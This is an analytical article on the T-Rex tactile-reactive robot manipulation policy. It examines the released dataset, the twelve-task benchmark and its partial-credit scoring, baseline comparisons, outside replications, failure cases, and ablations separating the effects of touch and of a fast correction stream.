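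But T-Rex's mid-training has to teach more than touch. SimpleTouch started from π0.5, which had already learned from robot data, and controlled a single arm with a two-jawed gripper. T-Rex's first stage uses only human video, so the model still has to learn to control two robot arms and 44 finger joints. Fifty demonstrations may be enough to learn what a squeeze feels like in a gripper but too few for ten fingers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither dexterous hands nor high-frequency touch feedback.

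On Yang and colleagues' real robot, a new touch reading reached the policy only every 1.25 or 2.5 seconds, depending on the task. In simulation, taking observations twice as often raised success from 58% to 85% on inserting a test tube into an angled hole, but lowered it from 68% to 42% on lifting a can. They attribute the losses to unnecessary new plans that interrupted a smooth movement. T-Rex might avoid some of these interruptions because its touch corrections within a chunk all start from the same draft.

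Simulation could also reduce the need for robot recordings. *TacCoRL* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds touch to a VLA by training it on simulated and real data together, then improves it in simulation through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Like SimpleTouch, it does not require large-scale touch pre-training.

### What other teams can use

The public T-Rex dataset is smaller than the one in the paper. The *T-Rex Dataset* card lists 5,464 episodes and 5,473,459 frames, or 50.7 hours at 30 frames a second, while the paper gives 7,755 episodes and 100 hours. The release still covers all 207 objects and 22 movements. Its MIT License allows commercial use as long as users keep the copyright notice.

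The release contains 70% of the episodes but only half the hours. Its episodes average 33 seconds, and the remaining 2,291 would have to average 77 seconds, even though the paper says three quarters of all episodes last 41 seconds or less. Niu and colleagues may have held back mostly long recordings. They also cut frames that showed the operators' hands from the released episodes, which could explain part of the difference.

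According to humanoid.guide, Jim Fan called the half-size release the largest public tactile dataset that the team knew of. It includes the raw touch images, so other researchers can test whether adding them would improve the policy.

The team has also released the mid-trained model, which lets others skip the first two stages. physer, who published the independent reproduction, trained this model for another 2,000 steps on 144 of the public episodes. This shows that others can continue the training, but not that they would get the same scores on a real robot.

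Repeating the robot tests would require a Vega-1, two Wave hands, three cameras, and the gloves and trackers for recording demonstrations. At the listed price, the hands alone would cost $100,000. The public dataset contains the basic movements, but its card does not list the demonstrations of the test tasks. A team without them would have to record about 1,200 demonstrations to cover all twelve tasks.

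A smaller group could fine-tune the model with fewer H100 processors than the team's 24 if it trained for longer. Repeating the pre-training would be much harder. Zheng and colleagues used 256 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 processors for that stage of EgoScale, and a new team would also need more than 20,000 hours of suitable video.

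## The twelve test tasks and the results

Niu and colleagues designed twelve tabletop tasks to test how well a robot responds to touch. Ten of them need both hands. The *T-Rex Tasks* page on the project's website lists each task's instruction and scoring rules.

### What the robot has to do

In four of the tasks, the main difficulty is controlling force. The robot turns a single page of a book with its right index finger and smooths it flat. It moves an egg from a green tray to a yellow one. It wipes colored stains off a plate with its right hand while its left holds the plate steady. It picks up a toothbrush in one hand and a tube of toothpaste in the other, squeezes a bead onto the bristles and puts both back.

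Two tasks depend more on feeling the shape of a contact. In one, the robot twists exactly one plastic cup off a nested stack. In the other, it picks up a face-down mahjong tile and feels the pattern with its right hand. It then slides open the matching one of three boxes with its left hand and puts the tile inside.

The other six combine these demands in longer sequences, often with an insertion or a handover between hands. The robot opens a padlock with a key and screws a light bulb into a socket until it lights up. It slides the top card off a deck and stands it in a holder. It also pulls one of two cards out of a sleeve while keeping the other inside. In the tablet task, it presses a button to open a compartment, flips up the lid, puts in a small ball in place of the tablet, and closes the lid. In the chemistry task, it draws acid into a dropper, adds it to a blue alkaline solution, and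 swirls the beaker until the color changes.

### Trials and partial credit

Each system attempted each task 16 times, and Niu and colleagues varied the positions and rotations of the objects between trials. In each trial, the robot earns credit for every step it completes, up to 1 point for the whole task. The task score is the average over the 16 trials, expressed as a percentage.

*T-Rex Tasks* describes two kinds of scoring. An additive rubric gives points for each completed step, while a progress-based rubric gives one score for how far the robot got. The page marks all twelve tasks as additive, so a robot can miss the most important step and still earn points for later ones. In the toothpaste task, a robot earns 0.6 points for picking up the brush and tube and putting them back, even if no toothpaste comes out. EgoScale could have scored its 38 on this task without a single successful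 squeeze. To score 66, T-Rex must have put toothpaste on the brush in at least three of the 16 trials.

Some of the rules are also imprecise. In the chemistry task, the instruction specifies a green or yellow liquid, but the rubric requires a colorless one. The indicator, bromothymol blue, turns yellow in acid, so the graders presumably accepted a very pale yellow. Niu and colleagues do not say whether the graders knew which system they were scoring or whether every system had the same starting positions.

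### What a score of 75 means for the egg

The egg task has four steps, which the robot has to complete in order. It earns 0.2 points for touching the egg without knocking it off the table, 0.3 for lifting it without cracking it, 0.2 for carrying it above the yellow tray and 0.3 for releasing it intact inside. A trial can therefore end with 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 or 1 point.

T-Rex scored 75, which is 12 points from 16 trials. Very different sets of trials add up to 12:

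| How the trial ended | Points each | Fewest complete transfers | Most complete transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg placed intact | 1.0 | 4 | 12 |
| Egg carried but not placed | 0.7 | 10 | 0 |
| Egg lifted but not carried | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Egg touched but not lifted | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| No points | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total points | | 12 | 12 |

T-Rex may have delivered anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of the eggs. EgoScale's score of 44 is consistent with zero to seven complete transfers. These ranges overlap, so the scores alone do not prove that T-Rex delivered more eggs, although it probably did.

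T-Rex must have lifted the egg intact in at least 11 of its 16 trials, because it could not otherwise have reached 12 points. EgoScale did so between 5 and 14 times. A robot without touch can therefore lift an egg intact at least some of the time, which is less surprising given the egg's wide range of safe grip forces.

The same arithmetic works for other tasks, assuming the robot completes the steps in order:

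| Task | Complete trials out of 16, T-Rex | Complete trials out of 16, EgoScale |
|---|---|---|
| Flip page | 15 | 3 to 10 |
| Transfer egg | 4 to 12 | 0 to 7 |
| Open lock | 0 to 7 | 0 to 3 |
| Refill tablet | 0 to 6 | 0 to 2 |
| Screw in light bulb | 0 to 5 | 0 to 2 |

T-Rex's score on the page task is only possible if it completed 15 trials, so its lead there is clear. On the light bulb task, it could have scored 35 without ever turning the bulb, because picking the bulb up, passing it to the other hand and holding the socket earn up to 0.4 points per trial. T-Rex lit the bulb in at most five of the 16 trials.

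The average score of 65 can also include partial credit for incomplete trials, so T-Rex completed at most 65% of its trials and probably fewer. Niu and colleagues do not report the completion rate, although they must have known it when they calculated the scores.

### The scores

T-Rex had the highest score of the seven systems on every task.

| Main demand | Task | T-Rex | EgoScale | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
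| Force | Flip page | 96 | 68 | 28 |
| Force | Transfer egg | 75 | 44 | 31 |
| Force | Wipe plate | 69 | 34 | 35 |
| Force | Apply toothpaste | 66 | 38 | 28 |
| Shape | Split cups | 78 | 33 | 45 |
| Shape | Sort mahjong | 65 | 36 | 29 |
| Both | Open lock | 47 | 19 | 28 |
| Both | Refill tablet | 41 | 12 | 29 |
| Both | Acid-base neutralization | 76 | 43 | 33 |
| Both | Extract card | 70 | 41 | 29 |
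| Both | Deal poker | 57 | 28 | 29 |
| Both | Screw in light bulb | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| | Average | 65 | 35 | 30 |

T-Rex leads EgoScale by 30 percentage points, as the project page *T-Rex Tactile-Reactive Dexterous Manipulation* correctly says. The paper's abstract calls the score "over 30% higher", which could also mean an increase from 35 to about 46. In relative terms, T-Rex's score is 87% higher.

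T-Rex's lead on all twelve tasks is very unlikely to be luck. If the two systems were equally good, T-Rex would lead on every task only about once in 4,000 such comparisons. The size of its lead on any single task is much less certain, because each task had only 16 trials.

Both systems did worse on longer tasks. T-Rex averaged 77 on the four force tasks and 54 on the six that combine force and shape, while EgoScale averaged 46 and 27. Longer tasks have more steps that can fail, and dropping a key or bulb makes most of the later steps impossible.

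In the mahjong task, a robot that handled every tile perfectly but guessed the box would be right a third of the time. It would score 40 on average if a wrong guess got only the 0.1 points for picking up the tile. EgoScale, which has no sense of touch, scored 36. T-Rex scored 65, well above 40, so it probably identified many of the tiles, most likely by touch.

T-Rex leads by 28 to 31 points on eight of the twelve tasks, which is surprisingly even given how much the tasks differ in their dependence on touch. This could be because much of the lead comes from a general advantage, such as more practice with this robot.

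### The other competitors

Niu and colleagues ran all six competing systems themselves. Apart from EgoScale, none averaged more than 17.

| System | Average | What it is | Touch input |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoScale | 35 | Large policy pre-trained on human video | None |
| π0.5 | 17 | Large VLA pre-trained on robot data | None |
| Tactile-VLA | 15 | VLA that combines force and position control | Wrenches |
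| π0.5 + tactile | 6 | π0.5 with force readings added to its input | Current wrenches |
| Reactive Diffusion Policy | 6 | Small two-speed policy trained on one task at a time | Wrenches |
| ViTacFormer | 3 | Small policy that combines images with touch and predicts future touch | Wrenches |

The two small policies had no pre-training and learned each task from 100 demonstrations. Niu and colleagues conclude from the policies' low scores that large-scale pre-training is essential for this kind of work. The scores support this conclusion for 100 demonstrations per task, but not when a team can record thousands.

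### How fair the comparison is

All seven systems controlled the same robot, learned each task from the same demonstrations and were scored by the same rules.

The biggest difference is that only T-Rex trained on the 100 hours of robot recordings. On the six ablation tasks, EgoScale averaged 36, the full T-Rex 65, and T-Rex without those recordings 45. Without the recordings, T-Rex's lead over EgoScale shrinks from 29 points to about 9.

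Giving T-Rex this data was reasonable, since the dataset is part of what the team built and anyone choosing a system for a real robot would want to use it. But EgoScale could have trained on the images and movements in the same recordings, ignoring the touch readings. Niu and colleagues do not report such a test. It would have been the most useful addition to the comparison, because both systems would then have had the same training on the robot.

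The competitor called EgoScale also differs somewhat from the system in the EgoScale paper. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned NVIDIA's public GR00T N1.7 model separately for each task. They mention no middle training stage, although the original EgoScale method had one.

Several competitors were designed for different hardware. Tactile-VLA was built for images from a camera-based touch sensor, but here it received only wrenches. ViTacFormer was built for a hand with 21 joints, some of which moved together, so the team extended the model to control all 22 joints of the Wave hand. Reactive Diffusion Policy was designed for parallel grippers. None of the competitors received the deformation maps, which probably put them at a disadvantage on tasks such as sorting mahjong tiles.

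Niu and colleagues state that all systems used the same action space, meaning the same kind of movement commands. But according to their appendix, π0.5 set the arm's joint angles directly, while T-Rex specified how far to move the wrists. Wrist movements often transfer better when an object is in a new place, so this difference may have lowered π0.5's score.

The training settings also differed. T-Rex processed 384 examples at a time on 24 processors, while EgoScale processed 32 and π0.5 processed 16, each on eight processors. Niu and colleagues do not report how long they fine-tuned T-Rex on each task, so it is unclear whether it had more training overall. They also do not describe how much effort they put into finding good settings for the competitors.

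Results from other groups suggest that the ranking of the weaker systems is plausible. In simulated tests by Yang and colleagues, Tactile-VLA succeeded in 42% of trials and π0.5 in 46%, so the version with touch did slightly worse there too. The same group's SimpleTouch showed that π0.5 can benefit greatly from touch with a better design, so "π0.5 + tactile" is a weak example of what such a model can do.

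Reactive Diffusion Policy also looks better in other tests. It succeeded in 42% of trials in a simulated comparison using simpler grippers, against 51% for π0.5, and beat π0.5 by 75% to 48% at inserting a tube. Its score of 6 on Niu and colleagues' tasks is therefore probably due more to the change to ten fingers than to the basic idea of a fast touch controller.

### Tests by other groups

The group behind that simulated comparison also tested T-Rex on real robots. *TacForcing* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used Wave hands on two other robots, the Sharpa North and a pair of RealMan arms, for tasks that included inserting a battery, closing lids, wiping a board and moving liquid with a dropper. *WiTac* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reported another test on the Sharpa North with four tasks: inserting a battery, wiping a bowl, unplugging and replugging a USB connector,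 and opening a cabinet with a key.

Both groups compared their own new methods with T-Rex. They also tested GR00T N1.7, the model that Niu and colleagues used for EgoScale. The percentages are success rates without partial credit.

| Policy | Zhou and colleagues, 96 trials | He and colleagues, 80 trials |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 26% | 44% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 45% | 38% |
| FTP-1 | 51% | 40% |
| T-Rex | 51% | 50% |
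| The group's own best system | 66% | 66% |

T-Rex again beat GR00T N1.7 in both tests, but by much less, with six more successes in 96 trials and ten more in 80. Either difference could be due to chance, and together they are only suggestive evidence that T-Rex is better. T-Rex tied with FTP-1 in Zhou and colleagues' test and beat it by eight successes in He and colleagues' test.

There are good reasons T-Rex might do worse in these tests than in its own. Its 100 hours of robot data come from the Vega-1, so some of that training may not transfer to other arms and cameras. Zhou and colleagues trained T-Rex with its official code but do not say whether they started from the released model. If they didn't, they left out the training stages that contributed most to its original score. Both groups also had an interest in showing that their own system was better, as Niu and colleagues did in June.

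The two groups are not fully independent of each other, since three researchers worked on both papers and both teams include people from Sharpa, which makes the hands. But both groups are separate from the T-Rex team, and their results are the best outside evidence so far on how T-Rex performs on real robots.

Their battery tasks also show how much scores depend on the setup. GR00T N1.7 inserted the battery in 12 of 16 trials for Zhou and colleagues but only 6 of 20 for He and colleagues, even though they provided twice as many demonstrations. T-Rex succeeded in 8 of 16 and 9 of 20, so it did clearly worse than GR00T N1.7 in the first version of the task and better in the second. The batteries, slots and cameras may have differed, and such details can evidently matter as much as the choice of policy.

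Neither group repeated the original twelve tasks, and nobody outside the T-Rex team appears to have published results from repeating them. The later tests suggest that T-Rex works on more than one robot, but not that a 30-point lead is typical.

### How the robot fails

According to Spider's Web, robots fail at simple handling tasks because they squeeze slightly too hard or place their fingers badly. T-Rex still has both problems. Of the six failed trials that Niu and colleagues show, three mainly involve force or grip and three mainly involve positioning.

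| Task | What went wrong | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Open lock | The key slipped out of the fingers | Grip |
| Apply toothpaste | The hand squeezed out too much, and the brush failed to catch it | Force |
| Extract card | The fingers pushed unevenly as they slid the card out | Force |
| Transfer egg | The robot held the egg intact but missed its place in the tray | Position |
| Screw in light bulb | The bulb hit the socket instead of going in | Position |
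| Sort mahjong | The thumb was too low and opened two boxes at once | Position |

In the egg trial, the robot missed the tray but did not break the egg. Niu and colleagues credit force feedback with keeping the egg intact, but the robot still needed to know where the tray was. They attribute the miss to a common weakness of learning from demonstrations. A small error puts the robot in a position that no operator recorded, where its next movement is less reliable, and the errors can add up. A trial like this should earn 0.7 points. If it was one of the 16 scored trials, T-Rex completed at most ten transfers instead of twelve.

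In the mahjong trial, the robot chose the correct box, so it had probably identified the tile. It failed because its thumb also touched the lid of the neighboring box. Niu and colleagues describe this as poor coordination of individual fingers. The thumb's touch sensor may have registered the second lid, but the policy would have had to learn that this contact was a mistake.

The light bulb failure is harder to classify. Niu and colleagues blame imprecise visual alignment and movements that were too fast. Poor alignment is a vision problem, but a collision also produces a sudden force at the fingertips. A robot that reacted well to touch might stop, back off and feel for the opening, as people do when inserting a plug in the dark. T-Rex can learn this only if its demonstrations include such recoveries.

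Better use of touch may also prevent some positioning failures. He and colleagues compared ways of adding touch to GR00T N1.7 for the battery task. Misalignment caused 7 failures in 20 trials without touch, 4 with touch alone, and only 1 when the system combined the touch readings with close-up views from the wrist cameras. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that a contact is easier to interpret when the robot can also see the surrounding objects.

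The toothpaste failure is the clearest example of a correction that was missing or too weak. Niu and colleagues attribute it to overly forceful control caused by predicting movements in sequences. A soft tube gives way under the fingers, so the force may rise too little to reveal the problem even when toothpaste is already flowing.

For the card task, Niu and colleagues suggest that the model needs to make better use of how touch changes over time. It has half a second of force history, but pulling one card past another takes longer, and the correct force depends on how far the card has moved.

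Six selected examples do not show how common these problems are. Counts of each problem across all 192 trials would help other teams decide whether to work on better touch sensors, more accurate positioning or demonstrations that include recovery from mistakes.

### What remains untested

Niu and colleagues varied the positions of objects in the twelve tasks, but do not report changing the objects themselves. A robot that can move one kind of egg between the same two trays may have trouble with a smaller egg, a wet shell or a cardboard carton. Their published tests after task-specific training also do not cover new rooms or different lighting.

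The T-Rex paper also does not report how long the robot took or how many eggs it cracked. Moving slowly makes it easier to handle an egg safely but could make the robot too slow for a packing line. Failing to pick up an egg and breaking one can both earn 0.2 points, although a failed pickup loses a few seconds and a broken egg means stopping to clean the hand and the tray.

Each trial was also a single attempt. The team reports no long unattended runs, in which the robot would have to recover from its own mistakes and its sensors might drift. T-Rex's score means it delivered at most 12 of its 16 eggs. Even at that 75% success rate, it would have a 3% chance of moving a dozen eggs in a row without a failure.

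## How much of the gain comes from touch and from speed

To find out which parts of T-Rex matter most, Niu and colleagues removed some of them and tested what remained on six of the twelve tasks, with 16 trials per task. The egg task is not one of the six, so these ablations do not measure how much touch or speed helps with it.

| Version | Page | Toothpaste | Cups | Lock | Card | Bulb | Average |
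|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full T-Rex | 96 | 66 | 78 | 47 | 70 | 35 | 65.3 |
| Touch without the separate fast stream | 92 | 61 | 73 | 45 | 59 | 30 | 60.0 |
| Force only | 92 | 63 | 65 | 38 | 67 | 28 | 58.8 |
| No force-history codes | 89 | 58 | 72 | 44 | 58 | 29 | 58.3 |
| Deformation maps only | 82 | 57 | 71 | 36 | 55 | 25 | 54.3 |
| No touch | 76 | 39 | 58 | 23 | 34 | 20 | 41.7 |

### What each version lacks

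The version without touch receives no fingertip readings, and its average is 24 points below the full system's. The force-only version receives the current wrench and the codes that summarize the last half second of force, but not the deformation maps. The deformation-only version receives the maps but neither force input. The version without codes receives the current wrench and the maps, but no force history.

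The losses differ by task in ways that make physical sense. Removing the deformation maps causes a loss of 13 points on the cups, where the robot has to feel a thin plastic rim, but only 3 on the toothpaste. Removing the codes causes its largest loss, 12 points, on the card task, because the force changes as one card slides past another. With 16 trials per task, these patterns are only suggestive. physer's reproduction includes a simulated peg-insertion study that compares force codes, raw force and no touch, though on a different hand.

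The version without the fast stream matters for the headlines, but the paper describes it only as a synchronous baseline. It still uses touch, since Niu and colleagues list it as a change to the architecture and not to the touch inputs. Most likely, its tactile expert runs once per action chunk, straight after the action expert, and the robot carries out all 16 steps without another correction. If so, at 30 steps a second, the estimated average delay from a slip to a tighter grip would be 369 milliseconds, compared with 169 with the fast stream.

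Another possibility is that the whole model runs for every update, so the robot gets fresh touch readings but has to wait for the slow vision component. The 5-point difference would then measure how much waiting hurts performance. Other groups use "synchronous" in other ways. *VTLA-RL* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a gripper that carries out ten actions from each plan in both its synchronous and asynchronous modes. Between plans, a low-level controller keeps adjusting the grip using the measured force. T-Rex's motor loop has no access to touch, so if T-Rex ran its tactile expert only once per chunk, nothing would adjust the grip in response to touch between runs.

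### From 36 to 65 in three steps

On these six tasks EgoScale averages 36, close to its 35 on all twelve. The ablations provide one way to divide its gap to T-Rex:

| System | Average | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| EgoScale | 36.2 | |
| T-Rex without touch | 41.7 | 5.5 |
| T-Rex with touch but no fast stream | 60.0 | 18.3 |
| Full T-Rex | 65.3 | 5.3 |

By this count, the fast stream accounts for less than a fifth of the gap, and touch without the fast stream accounts for more than three fifths. The one test that removes only the fast stream shows a difference of 5 points. The blog post *[Paper Notes] T-Rex* nevertheless says the main results support the idea that touch is most useful when a policy can react through a separate fast pathway.

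T-Rex's lead was even across the twelve tasks, which suggested that much of it might come from extra practice with this robot. But if the version without touch had the same practice, then that practice and all other differences from EgoScale together added only 5.5 points. The paper does not specify whether that version repeated the 100 hours of robot training without touch or lost its touch inputs only during the final training on each task. If it had learned to rely on touch and then lost it, its score would understate what a T-Rex built for cameras alone could do.

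The differences also depend on the order in which the parts are added. Without touch readings, the fast stream has nothing new to respond to, so it would probably add nothing by itself. The 24-point loss from removing touch therefore already includes the 5 points from the fast stream, and adding the two figures would count those 5 points twice.

The two kinds of touch signal overlap as well. Compared with no touch, deformation maps alone add 13 points and force alone adds 17, but together they add 24 rather than 30. A robot can learn some things, such as whether it is holding anything, from either the shape of a dent or the force.

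The gains from touch and from the training stages also overlap, because T-Rex first learns to use touch from the robot recordings. Removing touch lowers the score by 24 points, removing the fast stream by 5, removing the human video by 31 and removing the robot recordings by 21. These losses add up to 81 points, which is more than the full system's score.

### Could the 5 points be chance?

The full system beats the version without the fast stream on all six tasks, by 4, 5, 5, 2, 11 and 5 points. If the fast stream made no difference, each task would be equally likely to favor either version, and all six would point the same way with probability

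p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03

The factor of 2 covers the case where all six favor the slower version. This calculation, called a sign test, gives some evidence for a real effect, but it doesn't account for the size of the differences. It also treats the six tasks as independent. All six policies for a given version probably started from the same mid-trained model, so if that model's training happened to go well, several scores could rise together.

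The other approach is to ask how much an average over 96 trials varies by chance. If s is the typical spread of scores between trials of the same task, the standard error of the difference between two versions is:

SE = s × √(2/96)

Neither the paper nor its project page, *T-Rex Tactile-Reactive Dexterous Manipulation*, gives the spread. If every trial scored either 0 or 1, the spread would be at its largest and the standard error would be 6 to 7 points, which is more than the difference. Partial credit makes the spread smaller. With s = 0.3, a plausible value, the standard error is 4.3 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 14. The data are therefore compatible with the fast stream having no effect or having twice the measured effect.

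The evidence for an effect of touch is much stronger. Even if the scores varied as much as possible, a 24-point difference would be more than three standard errors. The evidence is of intermediate strength for the losses of 7 to 11 points in the versions with only some of the touch signals. These versions all did worse than the full system on every task, but their averages of 58.3, 58.8 and 60.0 are too close to rank the missing parts by importance.

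The six differences are oddly similar. With s = 0.3, each task's difference would have a standard error of about 11 points, yet five of the six lie between 2 and 5. The trials may have varied less than s = 0.3 assumes, or both versions may have started from the same object positions, which would make their scores rise and fall together. In either case, the 5-point difference would be more reliable than the calculation suggests.

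Scores for individual trials could settle much of this. An analyst could shuffle the two versions' scores within each task thousands of times and count how often a gap of 5 points appears by chance. If the starting positions matched, the analyst could compare the trials in pairs, which would detect smaller differences. The credit given for each step would also show whether the fast stream helps the robot insert a key, as it should, or only pick one up.

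Another weakness is that every ablation is compared with the same 96 trials of the full system. If T-Rex happened to score unusually well in those trials, every part of it would look more useful than it is. Trial scores would not solve this problem. Repeating the test would, but with s = 0.3 and unmatched trials, a team would need about 500 trials per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect.

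### The case for speed

The fast stream helped most on the card task, raising the score from 59 to 70. Timing should matter most there because the fingers have to keep adjusting their force. Removing all touch also lowered the score most on this task, by 36 points. On the lock task, the fast stream added only 2 points, perhaps because a robot can pause while aligning a key without making matters worse.

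An average can also hide rare events in which speed decides the outcome. Suppose an object slips in one trial out of eight. The slower version always drops it and scores zero, while the faster one catches it half the time and completes the task. The faster version would drop half as many objects, but its average score would be only about 6 points higher. For a robot that handles eggs all day, fewer drops may matter more than that difference suggests.

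*OmniVTA* (2026) describes another touch controller whose design reflects this view. The controller is reflex-like and runs 60 times a second. Its training examples include normal contact, where the correct adjustment is zero, and abnormal contact, where the correct adjustment is whatever an expert did to recover. It therefore learns to leave the plan unchanged most of the time. In a test where most trials go smoothly, such a controller would have little to correct.

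Niu and colleagues report no tests in which they deliberately disturbed the objects. A more direct test of the fast stream would be to tug on the egg, wet the key or add weight to a cup during a lift, then compare how often each version keeps its grip.

The 5 points may also be a poor measure of how much truly fast touch would help, because T-Rex is still fairly slow. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (2026) gives 50 milliseconds as the longest acceptable reaction time for events such as slip. T-Rex probably takes 127 to 169 milliseconds on average, so its ablation compares two slow responses, one somewhat faster than the other. The fast part of *Reactive Diffusion Policy* (2025) needs less than 1 millisecond of computation, so a learned correction can be much quicker, although computation is probably only a small part of T-Rex's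 delay.

### How much of the movement to leave to touch

Niu and colleagues also varied the point at which the tactile expert takes over from the action expert, and an intermediate point scored best. This fits the design, because the tactile expert needs both a useful draft and room to change it.

The paper's explanation appears to reverse the two extremes. It links a small τ_split to too little guidance from the action expert, but a small value gives the action expert more of the ten steps, for example eight at τ_split = 0.2, compared with six at the standard 0.4. The explanation is correct if "small" refers to the action expert's number of steps, the quantity shown in the team's graph.

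This test changes how strongly touch can affect a movement, and presumably not how often, so it provides no separate evidence about speed. The choice of split may also slightly inflate the gains measured in the other ablations. If the team chose the split by comparing scores on the same tasks, the chosen setting may have scored well partly by luck, and the team did not tune the versions with parts removed in the same way.

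### Why touch made π0.5 worse

Adding touch does not always help. π0.5 averaged 17 on the twelve tasks, but only 6 when Niu and colleagues added force readings. Its score fell on every task, from 1 point on the plate task to 28 on the page task, so chance is an unlikely explanation. EgoScale scored 68 on the page task without touch, so the force readings must have disrupted movements that π0.5 could otherwise have made from images.

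The team gave π0.5 touch input simply by adding 60 numbers to the list it already takes describing the robot's state. These numbers are the current force and torque readings from each of ten fingertips. The team did not add a tactile expert, force history or deformation maps.

The lack of history may be one cause, but it does not explain why the score fell below that of the version without touch. Adding the current wrench to the deformation maps raised T-Rex's average from 54 to 58, even without the force-history codes. A slow update rate does not convincingly explain the drop either, because touch added 18 points to T-Rex even without the fast stream.

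A more likely cause is that π0.5 had never received these inputs in pre-training. They could disrupt what it had learned about its other inputs, especially if they change abruptly at contact. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TF²-Steering*, suggest a similar explanation for their own results. They combined all the touch images into one picture and gave it to π0.5 as an extra camera view. Its average score on six real tasks fell from 40.2 to 35.2, while its success rate in simulation barely changed, from 55.7% to 56.0%. They did not test the explanation, and a 5-point drop over 120 trials could also be chance.

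The small number of demonstrations may have made the problem worse. With 100 examples per task, a policy can learn coincidences, such as lifting only when the thumb sensor reads the exact force one operator used. If the robot grips slightly differently, it may never start the lift. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation* describes a related difficulty in which training often becomes unstable when a policy simply combines touch and images, because touch is brief and sparse while images arrive constantly. But the shortage of demonstrations cannot be the whole explanation, since SimpleTouch improved π0.5 with only 50 per task by adding a separate tactile expert.

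Niu and colleagues tested none of these causes on π0.5 itself. One simple test would be to add the 60 inputs but keep them at zero during both training and use. If the score still fell, the cause would be the change to the model's input. If it recovered, the cause would be what the policy learned from the force readings. Repeating the test with 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations would show whether more data helps.

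### Faster touch in other systems

Chen and colleagues ran the closest equivalent to T-Rex's speed ablation, on two UR5e arms with the same model of Sharpa hand. Their system also plans slowly and corrects quickly, but unlike in T-Rex, both experts work on every step from noise to movement. The tactile expert adds a correction Δv to the action expert's velocity:

v = v_base + Δv

Once per chunk, the system also forecasts what the fingertips will feel, and it uses this forecast alongside the actual readings. For the synchronous version, Chen and colleagues ran the planning and correction parts at the same rate. They trained each version separately, starting from the same model, and tested it on twisting off a bottle cap, closing a zipper and separating cups, with 20 trials per task. The scores include partial credit.

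| Version | Cap | Zipper | Cups | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 67 | 60 | 90 | 72.3 |
| No touch forecasts | 61 | 58 | 90 | 69.7 |
| Planning and correction at the same rate | 56 | 54 | 90 | 66.7 |
| Forecasts but no actual touch readings | 54 | 49 | 86 | 63.0 |
| No touch | 51 | 50 | 84 | 61.7 |

Separating the two rates added 5.7 points, almost the same as in T-Rex. The gain was 11 points on the bottle cap, another task with continuous sliding and turning, and zero on the cups. The agreement between the two studies makes a modest benefit more believable, but this study had only 60 trials per version, so its result could also be chance. The synchronous version was also trained without delayed touch readings, so some of the 5.7 points may come from that difference in training rather than from speed.

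Speed seems to account for a larger share of the gain from touch here than in T-Rex. All touch inputs together added 10.7 points, and the synchronous version lost about half of that gain, compared with less than a quarter in T-Rex.

How touch enters the plan mattered more than the update rate. A version in which the action expert finished the movement before the tactile part corrected it averaged 61.3, no better than having no touch. T-Rex brings touch in before the movement is finished. Its ablation without the fast stream does too, which may help explain why it still scored 60.

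A different kind of experiment found almost no benefit from more frequent updates. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *T-WLA*, built a system that plans from images and edits each plan three times using recent touch. They tested the timing by having the system predict the next movements in recordings of human hands. It made a plan every 100 milliseconds and edited it at 0, 33 and 67 milliseconds. The three edits reduced the average finger error from 0.417 to 0.256 centimeters. A single edit, which also used a sparser touch history, reduced it to 0.261, keeping 97% of the gain. Holding the touch input fixed throughout the plan made almost no difference.

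Reversing the contact strength, so that firm contact looked weak, removed only 3 to 9% of the gain, so the editor seems to have relied little on contact strength in this test. It may have learned mostly to correct regular errors in the visual plan, a task that does not require fresh touch readings.

A recording also doesn't change in response to the system's predictions. If the system predicts too weak a grip, the object in the recording stays in the person's hand and the next touch reading is unaffected. On a robot, the object would slip, and the system could use the next reading to correct its grip. The test also covered only a tenth of a second at a time, while a T-Rex chunk probably lasts about half a second. The test is therefore weak evidence against fast touch on a real robot.

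Zhou, Chen and colleagues tested touch on a real robot, with four tasks and 30 demonstrations each. Success rose from 44% without touch to 51% with it, and from 17% to 22% for moving an egg. The version without touch also made no edits between plans, so this comparison measures the combined effect of touch and speed. They ran T-Rex too, and it averaged 23% and moved the egg successfully in only 4% of trials. Their robot had different hands and fewer demonstrations than in the original T-Rex tests, but the result still shows that a fast touch controller does not guarantee good egg handling.

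In a bench test of the same group's equipment, the editor produced up to 14.5 corrections a second, but each fingertip delivered only 8.3 new readings a second. Some corrections therefore had no new touch information from a given finger, and a faster editor would not have changed that.

More frequent corrections can also slow a robot down. Chen and colleagues tested T-Rex on their own six tasks, where it averaged 62, compared with 40 for π0.5. They found that T-Rex's fixed schedule of one touch update every four steps slowed some tasks, particularly wiping a whiteboard. Their own system lets the user change the interval for each task. SimpleTouch's mixed results with more frequent observations are another reason to make the interval adjustable.
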